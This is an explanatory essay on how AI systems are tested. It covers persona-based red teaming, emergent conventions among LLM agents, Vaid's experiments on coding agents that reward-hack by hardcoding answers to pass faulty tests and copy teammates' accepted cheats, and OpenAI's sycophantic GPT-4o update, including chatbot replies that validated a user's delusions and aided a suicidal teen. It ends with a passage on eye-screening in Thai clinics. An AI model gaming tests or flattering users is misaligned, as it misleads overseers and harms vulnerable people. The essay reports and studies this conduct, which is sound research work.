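Most published work on red teaming now uses automated methods, which make up 190 of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. Some developers have tried to add testers' identities back in. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite attacks from the point of view of invented experts or ordinary users, which raised the success rate by up to 144% compared with an existing automated method. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a version in which developers can supply a persona or let the software generate one. The method is much cheaper than recruiting people and doesn't distress anyone while it runs. However, a persona is based only on what the model has learned about such people, so it may reproduce the model's stereotypes and omissions.

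Combining software and people may work better. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that software could search through combinations of parameters while people choose the areas to explore and judge the difficult cases. Those people would still need support, and Gillespie and colleagues fear that automation could make their work less visible and divert money from their well-being.

Social scientists do not seem to have gained much of a role in red teaming. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. Nineteen studied only single exchanges, which are also what most safety benchmarks cover. Only three of the 22 came from industry, so companies may do better than these interviews suggest.

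*Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China, reports that organisations often neglected user research and that distressing work fell disproportionately on marginalised groups. One team checked AI-written comments on a social media platform against keyword lists, and its members discussed only the words assigned to them. A team that works this way is unlikely to discover that users are complaining about bad advice.

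One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked a model in English and in Chinese whether prolonged phone use harms the eyes. The English answer was that it would inevitably ruin the user's sight, while the Chinese answer was not to worry. Another interviewee argued that multilingual is not the same as multicultural, because a reply that sounds fine in English, such as "that's a good question", can sound strange in Korean. Translating STAR's instructions into Korean would not have produced any attacks about universities outside Seoul, because its targets were only races and genders. The software could easily take other categories, such as Weidinger and colleagues' example of caste, but someone who knows the country has to identify which categories matter there.

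## Social experiments on groups of AI agents

Red teamers usually test one model in one conversation. But companies increasingly use models as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, and run them in teams whose members read each other's work. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes three prominent recent incidents involving several agents acting together, including one in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked another company. Researchers can study such teams much as social psychologists study people, by placing the agents in a situation, changing one thing about it and measuring how their behavior changes.

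In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed a scientific field for studying the behaviour of AI systems, modelled on ethology, the study of animal behaviour. They pointed out that the people who study AI systems are mostly the engineers who build them, and that engineers rarely learn how to run experiments on behaviour. In *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, published in Nautilus, Rahwan and Cebrian wrote that researchers could study machines "without necessarily appealing to the machine's internal mechanisms". This approach is useful because a model's internal states are hard to interpret, companies keep many of their systems secret, and some behaviour appears only when machines interact.

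Rahwan and colleagues take four questions about behaviour from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen: what internal mechanism produces it, how it develops, what function it serves and how it evolved. Researchers can study behaviour before they can answer the first question, just as a biologist can find out when a bird sings before anyone knows how its brain produces the song.

### The naming game

A convention is an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that a group shares, such as shaking hands instead of bowing. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models would develop conventions by having them play the naming game, which researchers had earlier tried with human volunteers. A typical population had 24 agents, all copies of the same model. Each interaction went as follows:

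- Software picked two agents at random.
- Each agent received a list of ten letters in random order and a record of its last five interactions, including what it and its partners had chosen.
- Each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice.
- If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise both lost 50.

Agents were instructed to maximise their own points in a game with one partner. The instructions did not mention a population, so no agent had been told to help the whole group agree.

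Two agents choosing at random from ten letters match only one time in ten, so most early interactions failed. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, then one quickly took over. Three of the four models tested reached a shared letter within 15 rounds, where a round is as many interactions as there are agents. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

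The letters should have been equally likely to win, but they were not. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet all 40 populations of these agents settled on M. The bias appeared once agents had a history:

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it chooses M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
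| It chose Q and its partner chose M | 95.1% |
| It chose M and its partner chose Q | 0.5% |
| It chose Q against M, then M against Q | 54.9% |
| It chose M against Q, then Q against M | 84.8% |

After one failure, an agent nearly always switched to its partner's letter. The last two rows show the same situation with the letters swapped, so they would add up to 100% if the agent treated the letters alike. They add up to about 140%, so agents favoured M after two failures, which made M more likely to succeed for their next partners. The model had this tendency from the start, but testing an agent with an empty memory could not reveal it.

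The process that produces a harmless preference for M can also affect words for social groups. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used 11 pairs of words, such as "straight" and "gay". They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated large groups from those probabilities. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Individual agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but two models' populations converged on "her" and the other two on "his".

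Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word, but that size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A company that tests a group of five agents may therefore get a different result than it will with 500.

### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how stable a convention was by starting with populations in which every agent remembered only one letter. They then introduced a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter, whatever their partners did. M was the stronger letter, meaning that populations tended to settle on it when left alone.

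| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned convention Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 populations abandoned convention M only when committed agents made up two-thirds of the population. An earlier experiment with people had found that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention, but no single threshold fits the models. The Llama 3 figures are not strictly comparable with the others because they come from only three runs per experiment and the agents had a shorter memory.

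In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubted that the agents had developed conventions spontaneously. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether the models recognised it. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. The agents might therefore have been reproducing published research from their training data.

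*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) answers that every model questioned described a game against a single partner. If agents had stuck with their first success, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. The reply is most convincing about the bias and the minorities, because no textbook predicts that M will beat Q. It is weaker on agreement, since the scoring rewards matching and very simple programs also reach agreement in this game.

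### Cheating among coding agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

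Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong. Suppose the program should add up a list of numbers, and the faulty test expects 11 for the list 4, 6. Correct code returns 10 and fails the test. An agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 11 whenever the list is 4, 6. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

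Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. A shared file showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. In the first round the file was empty, but 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents given an empty file but not the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

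Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and another 64 that always submitted honest code. None of the code was labelled "accepted". Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On the other, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so one persistent cheater does not always lead others to cheat.

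### Random assignment and preregistration

The figures of 94% and 44% do not prove that seeing other agents cheat causes an agent to cheat. Some problems may lead to more cheating than others, so an agent and its teammates may cheat for the same reason. In a network, an agent's cheating may also cause its neighbours' cheating rather than result from it.

The evidence for the causal claim comes from the experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw. In experiments on people, random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more dishonest to begin with. Copies of a model start out identical, so researchers mainly need to balance the problems and the chance variation in the model's output. In most of the experiments, Vaid ran every condition on the same 14 problems, six times each. In several, Vaid took a real cheat from an earlier team, planted it in the file, and changed one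 feature at a time.

In one experiment, the file contained zero to three accepted cheats. With no cheat in the file, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and with one, 96% did. The share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated went up from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra started at 17% and reached 58%. These increases measure the effect of one cheat better than the gap between 7% and 94%, which also includes the effect of the sentence about acceptance.

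Preregistration means recording a plan before collecting the data. With 17 experiments and dozens of conditions, some differences will look striking by chance, and a researcher who chooses the outcome afterwards can report only those. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the design, the number of agents, the main outcome and the analysis code, and recorded a predicted range for the result. This makes it less likely that a chance difference will be mistaken for a real effect, though it doesn't fix a badly designed comparison. The protocols are in the project's own repository, which Vaid will release when the article is published, so outsiders cannot yet compare the plans with the results.

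### What a test of one agent would have missed

A company that tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have found a cheating rate of 7%, which it might have thought tolerable, and would not have learned that the rate could exceed 90% when agents shared their work. Vaid tested models that were already available to customers and reports no changes by their developers.

However, a company could discover the problem without a swarm. In many of Vaid's experiments, each agent worked separately, and its "teammates" were entries in a file that the researcher had prepared. A tester who thought to put a cheat in the file could have found the same effect with one agent.

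Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied how AI agents spread posts on social media. They told agents running on a small open model how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, and asked whether they would share it too. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared a post, an agent did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same proportion, an agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The researchers used measurements like these, taken from single agents, to predict accurately how far posts would spread through networks of 1,000 agents. Their predictions failed when they ignored the number of accounts each agent followed.

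These agents had no memory and answered only yes or no, so predicting the behavior of a team that writes code and exchanges messages would be harder. But both studies suggest that a test should include the social situation the agent will work in. Social science can help testers choose which situations to try. For example, Vaid's experiments varied the label on the cheat because research shows that people are more likely to break a rule when they see others break it with approval.

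### Do human concepts apply to models?

Vaid argues that an accepted cheat works like a social norm because it shows agents what the group tolerates. One objection is that words such as "norm" and "conformity" imply human psychology that a model may not have. Rahwan and colleagues had already warned against excessive anthropomorphism. A person may go along with a crowd because they fear ridicule or assume the crowd knows better, whereas a model may only be continuing a pattern in the text it receives. A count of copied cheats may therefore lack construct validity as a measure of conformity.

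Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, which means following others because they may be right, from normative conformity, which means following them to gain acceptance. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, found signs of both in up to five of six models. This does not show that a model wants acceptance, because it may have learned from human writing that people tend to agree with colleagues they will meet again.

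Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, would set psychology aside at first, because a search for human traits could miss norms that machines form in other ways. They propose three behavioural tests for a norm: whether the agents become more alike, whether the pattern depends on their present or past ability to reward or punish one another, and whether repeated runs settle on different patterns. The naming game with 24 agents passes all three, though only weakly on the third. Very large populations fail the third test because they always settle on the same word. Vaid's networks would probably fail the second because the agents could not reward or punish each other, in which case the cheating that spread through them was not a norm in this sense.

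The usual reply to the objection is that a prediction can be correct whatever mechanism produces the behavior. A company deciding whether its agents should share a file needs to know whether cheating will increase, and it can find out without settling whether agents feel pressure. Concepts developed to describe people can also suggest quite specific predictions. In pluralistic ignorance, people privately disagree with a view but wrongly think that most others support it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports a similar error in groups where 80% of the agents privately opposed a view. When asked after a discussion, the agents underestimated the opposition by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model.

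This reply works for situations close to those researchers have tested, but less well for a new model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, so a general rule that agents copy their teammates would have predicted its behavior incorrectly.

A company choosing a remedy also needs to know the mechanism. Vaid considers two explanations, that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission and that they learn a method from the teammate's code. Some results favour the first. For example, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway, which suggests that the code itself was useful to them. The cheat may not need to come from a teammate. When the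 file presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

Correct labels would solve the problem if agents cheated only because they thought it was permitted, but if they are also copying a method, the company may have to delete rejected cheats from the shared file. Vaid has not yet tested this. Warnings from honest agents helped when they came early enough. When the cheat had no label, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the file listed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see and so cannot write special cases for.

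## Testers' doubts and the release of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give testers' unquantified doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Some testers thought the update "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway, finishing on 25 April, and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how the company trained and tested the model and why it released the update.

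### How training came to favour flattery

In the last stage of training, OpenAI gives a model prompts, rates its responses and adjusts it so that highly rated responses become more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

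A small example shows how that can happen. One user mockingly asked the updated model whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it answered that the idea "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Suppose training compares a candid reply with a flattering one. The primary signal rates the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the thumbs, the combined reward is:

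reward = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × thumbs

| Weight on thumbs (w) | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candour |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | Candour |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattery |

These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no weights, but they also show why testing each change separately may not help. Two changes that each move the weight by 0.2 look harmless alone, but together they reverse the result. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that its changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial, but may have made the model sycophantic when combined.

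A thumbs-up also records how somebody feels about an answer before they act on it. The owner of the cereal café would learn whether the advice was good only after signing a lease. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### The evidence before the release

OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence when it made the decision.

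| Evidence | Result | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No test tracked it |
| Safety evaluations | Good enough to proceed | They dealt mostly with malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health |
| A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with other users' | Users liked the update | Flattery could improve the result |
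| Hands-on "vibe checks" by internal experts | Some testers felt that something was off | Yes, if a tester recognised it |

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied on much the same thing as the new reward signal, namely whether users liked the answers. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well on it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back every day. They may have returned because HH was more useful or because it was more flattering, and the number of returning users does not show which.

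OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

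Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion on Slack never became a formal objection, or if a specific complaint had become vague by the time it reached the decision-makers. OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague, while some of the newspaper's sources were anonymous and spoke months later. Whether the warning was specific matters because a team that hears only "something is off" still has to work out what to test, which it would already know from a complaint like "it flatters people."

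OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. A week later it called this "the wrong call" and said that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other tests. Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote in a blog post about OpenAI's account that the company's biggest miss was overruling the testers' vibe checks on the basis of automated tests and A/B results.

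The testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for model behaviour well. They were not social scientists, and they chatted with the model for a few days rather than studying the people who use it. The episode therefore provides evidence about how a company weighed qualitative judgement against quantitative results, but little about how well social research would have done.

### Can unease stop a release?

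Experienced testers probably find something odd in most new models, and a company that waited until nobody had doubts might never release anything. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 10 of 20 updates, including the only two with a serious fault. If unease alone blocks a release, the company holds back eight sound updates to stop two bad ones.

OpenAI has not published how often its testers doubted updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable the testers' judgement is. The doubts about HH became public only because the release failed, and Willison's criticism is easier to make in hindsight.

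But OpenAI could have treated the testers' unease as a reason to look further without giving them a veto. If each of the 10 doubtful updates in the example got three more days of testing, the total delay would be 30 days over 20 updates. In April, OpenAI could have spent three days giving HH bad business plans and comparing its praise with the previous version's. After the release, it took only a weekend of public use for the company to see that something was wrong, although by then it had far more conversations to learn from.

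A researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's published rules prohibited its models from being sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was already developing its own sycophancy tests, but they were not ready.

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. As with demeaning text, the answer depends on the definition of sycophancy. A test of whether the model echoes users' political opinions might have missed its praise for bad business plans. If the testers' complaint about over-the-top validation was as specific as the newspaper's sources remember, it would have helped OpenAI choose the right test.

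### Studies of emotional use

OpenAI did have social research on a closely related subject, users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In May 2024 it demonstrated a voice mode for the chatbot that sighed, paused for breath and flirted. Red teamers who tried it early began thanking the chatbot more often, and some said "I'll miss you" when testing ended. The company had never studied such attachment, so its safety researchers worked with an MIT Media Lab group that specialised in how people interact with computers. The two teams reported two studies about a month before the April update.

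In the first study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million real conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or the chatbot's use of pet names, so that no person had to read the conversations. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for up to three months and collected 4,076 survey responses. For most of the heavy users, any given cue appeared rarely or never, but for a small number it appeared in more than half of their conversations. The cues were more common among users who considered ChatGPT a friend. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in people's lives, such as a bereavement, had caused this.

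The second was a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each of them to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life.

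People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. Since participants chose how long to talk, this finding is a correlation. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose life got worse during the month might have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, and those who dropped out may have had different experiences.

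The randomised comparisons gave smaller and more complicated results. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those assigned either voice mode were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned text, but the advantage faded with heavy use. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. Overall, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

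These studies could not have shown that HH was unsafe, because they never compared a more sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one. But they contained two warnings relevant to the release. Phang and colleagues described how a model might exploit social cues, for example through sycophancy, to raise its preference ratings. A month later, OpenAI found something very similar in its own training. Phang and colleagues also advised looking at particular groups of users instead of averages. Like Uber's pass rate, a good average in an A/B test can hide serious harm to a few people.

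OpenAI could have searched the A/B test conversations for the same emotional cues, since the software already existed. In May, it acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a chatbot imitates the user, was not yet part of the release process. Employees had raised related concerns earlier. Around 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some replies contained disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

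### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to consider blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

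By the end of July, outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept these promises. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them. OpenAI began publishing test results in August, when it included sycophancy in GPT-5's system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. In October, it published an addendum on sensitive conversations after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and in November it released GPT-5.1 with its own system card.

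| Models compared | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest GPT-4o and the main GPT-5 model | Sycophancy, prepared messages (lower is better) | 0.145 and 0.052 |
| The same | Sycophancy in early A/B tests | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users |
| GPT-5 Instant, August and October 2025 | Emotional reliance (higher is better) | 0.507 and 0.976 |
| The same | Mental health (higher is better) | 0.273 and 0.926 |
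| GPT-5 Instant, October, and GPT-5.1 Instant | Both of the above | GPT-5.1 slightly worse |

The most relevant change is in the second row. In April the A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and by August OpenAI was also using A/B tests to measure how often it was sycophantic. But readers cannot tell from the 69% fall how much sycophancy remains.

A sycophancy test can miss failures in how a model handles mental health. OpenAI reported its large reduction in sycophancy in August, but that month's version of GPT-5 Instant gave acceptable answers to only 27% of the mental health test. The prompts may have been unusually difficult, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI also wrote these tests itself and had language models grade the answers.

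OpenAI announced in October that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future releases. It then released GPT-5.1 Instant, which scored slightly worse than its predecessor on both, so a lower score evidently does not automatically block a release. Readers also cannot tell from published scores whether the company has kept its promise about qualitative signals, because OpenAI would not normally publish a system card for a model that testers stopped.

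In October 2025, outside testers from Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They also found improvement: GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had already said that long conversations were a weakness, and it later introduced safety summaries, which record earlier signs of risk so that the model can take them into account.

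Some users disliked the less flattering GPT-5, showing the same preference that had helped HH win its A/B test. They told OpenAI that the model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI responded by offering a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one.

### Harm to users

HH was in general use for only about four days, and most of what is known about its effects comes from conversations that users posted online. Georgetown Law's brief describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Nobody has published a count of people harmed by the update.

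Withdrawing HH did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a late-March version, known internally as GG, which was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August, and OpenAI retired several GPT-4o variants only in February 2026, according to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

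Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters found the cases one by one, so the total cannot show how common such crises are, and the article does not sort the cases by version. The best-known death came two weeks before the HH update. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died on 11 April. The chatbot had at times suggested a crisis hotline, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family and given him instructions for a noose.

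After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some of these people would have been ill without it, so the figures indicate how many vulnerable people the chatbot reaches, not how many it has harmed. Allan Brooks alleges in a legal complaint (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) that ChatGPT drew him into delusions although he had no history of mental illness.

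In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

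The April episode alone does not show that OpenAI intended to produce flattery, since its published rules prohibited flattery and it withdrew HH within days. The states have a stronger argument about what the company knew, because it kept GG as the default after Altman had publicly called recent updates too sycophantic. By June 2026, state investigators had demanded documents about "sycophantic" behaviour, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. If those documents include the messages from the testers' Slack channel, they could show how specific the warning was.

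## Fieldwork in Thai clinics after an eye-screening model was built

Researchers at Google Health, unlike OpenAI's testers, studied a model by watching other people use it, namely nurses in 11 Thai clinics. The model detects diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. The disease can cause blindness, but doctors can often prevent blindness if they find the disease early. Google had already trained and tested its model when the researchers arrived in the clinics, whereas Elish had begun her fieldwork at Duke while Sepsis Watch was still in development.

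### Screening before the model

Thailand's health ministry set up a national screening programme in 2013, aiming to reach at least 60% of people with diabetes in each region. It reached fewer than half every year, partly because it had too few people trained to read the retinal photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports that there were 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of them worked in Bangkok, while most patients lived 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise.

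Nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, then usually waited another week or two for results. Some sent suspicious photographs by instant message and typically heard back within days. The whole process could take up to 10 weeks, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Google's system could in principle give a result in less than 10 minutes, while the patient was still at the clinic.

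### The test on stored photographs

The Nation's *Hospital-business partnership aims to combat blindness in Thailand* reports that Google built the model by paying 54 specialists to examine 130,000 photographs, which produced 880,000 diagnoses. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues then tested the model on photographs that the Thai programme had taken in 2015 and 2017. They compared it with 13 graders from the programme, one from each health region, and used panels of retinal specialists to decide the correct answers.

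On 25,326 readable photographs, the model found 97% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy (its sensitivity), and the human graders found 73%. The model correctly cleared 96% of healthy eyes (its specificity), slightly fewer than the graders' 98%.

The sensitivities are probably too high, because the specialists mostly checked photographs on which the model and the grader disagreed. If both missed the same disease, the researchers usually counted them as right. They estimated that a full check would have given a sensitivity of 86% for the model and 61% for the graders.

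Another 4,595 photographs, about 15% of the 29,943 collected, were left out of the comparison because the model, the grader or both had judged them unreadable. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledged that this may have inflated the model's performance. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, an October 2018 preprint of the study, Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018) had assumed that 20% of photographs would be unreadable and raised the planned number of patients from 6,112 to 7,450 to compensate.

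The test photographs came from ordinary Thai screening sites, although news coverage contrasted the model's success "in a lab" with its troubles in real life. Unlike in a clinic, no patient was waiting for the result. Researchers could make up for an unreadable photograph by using a slightly larger sample, whereas a clinic patient would have to make an extra trip.

### Eight months in the clinics

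Emma Beede, a user experience researcher at Google, and her colleagues visited the 11 clinics regularly over eight months. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) places the clinics in two provinces, Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. The team began observing eye screenings and interviewing nurses before the system arrived, so that they could record the old routine and what the nurses hoped for. Several nurses wanted the model to back up their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss, and one said, "They don't believe us."

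The system helped some nurses identify positive cases at once and refer patients sooner. Beede said one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with it. Patients did not much mind software reading their photographs. But the system often gave no result, partly because of a design choice.

Besides grading the disease, the model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether a photograph is good enough to grade. If the score falls below a threshold, the system gives no diagnosis. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a slightly dark photograph scores 0.7. The system rejects it, even if an experienced nurse can see that the retina looks healthy. A threshold of 0.6 would let the photograph through, along with others in which a shadow might hide disease. The real threshold is not public, but Google chose a strict one to protect the accuracy of the diagnoses.

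Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. These rejections would not lower the model's sensitivity as researchers usually report it, because they calculate it only from the images the system accepts.

Under the original study rules, a rejected photograph meant a referral, so nurses had to tell the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The share of patients referred could be larger than the share of photographs rejected. If 20% of photographs are unreadable and a patient is referred when either eye's photograph fails, between 20% and 40% of patients have to travel, depending on how often both photographs fail. Many would lose a day's work, and some had no car. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing a photograph to get it accepted, and were frustrated by rejections when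 they believed the eye was healthy. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the hardship a referral could cause.

Photographs that were good enough still had to be uploaded to Google's servers, which took 60 to 90 seconds each, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. With one photograph per eye, that is two to three minutes per patient, so a clinic uploading one photograph at a time could screen at most 20 to 30 patients an hour. One nurse described a morning when patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and staff screened only 10 in the first two hours. That is 12 minutes per patient, so outages and repeated photographs probably added to the delay. Some clinics had to reschedule appointments.

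### What the team could still change

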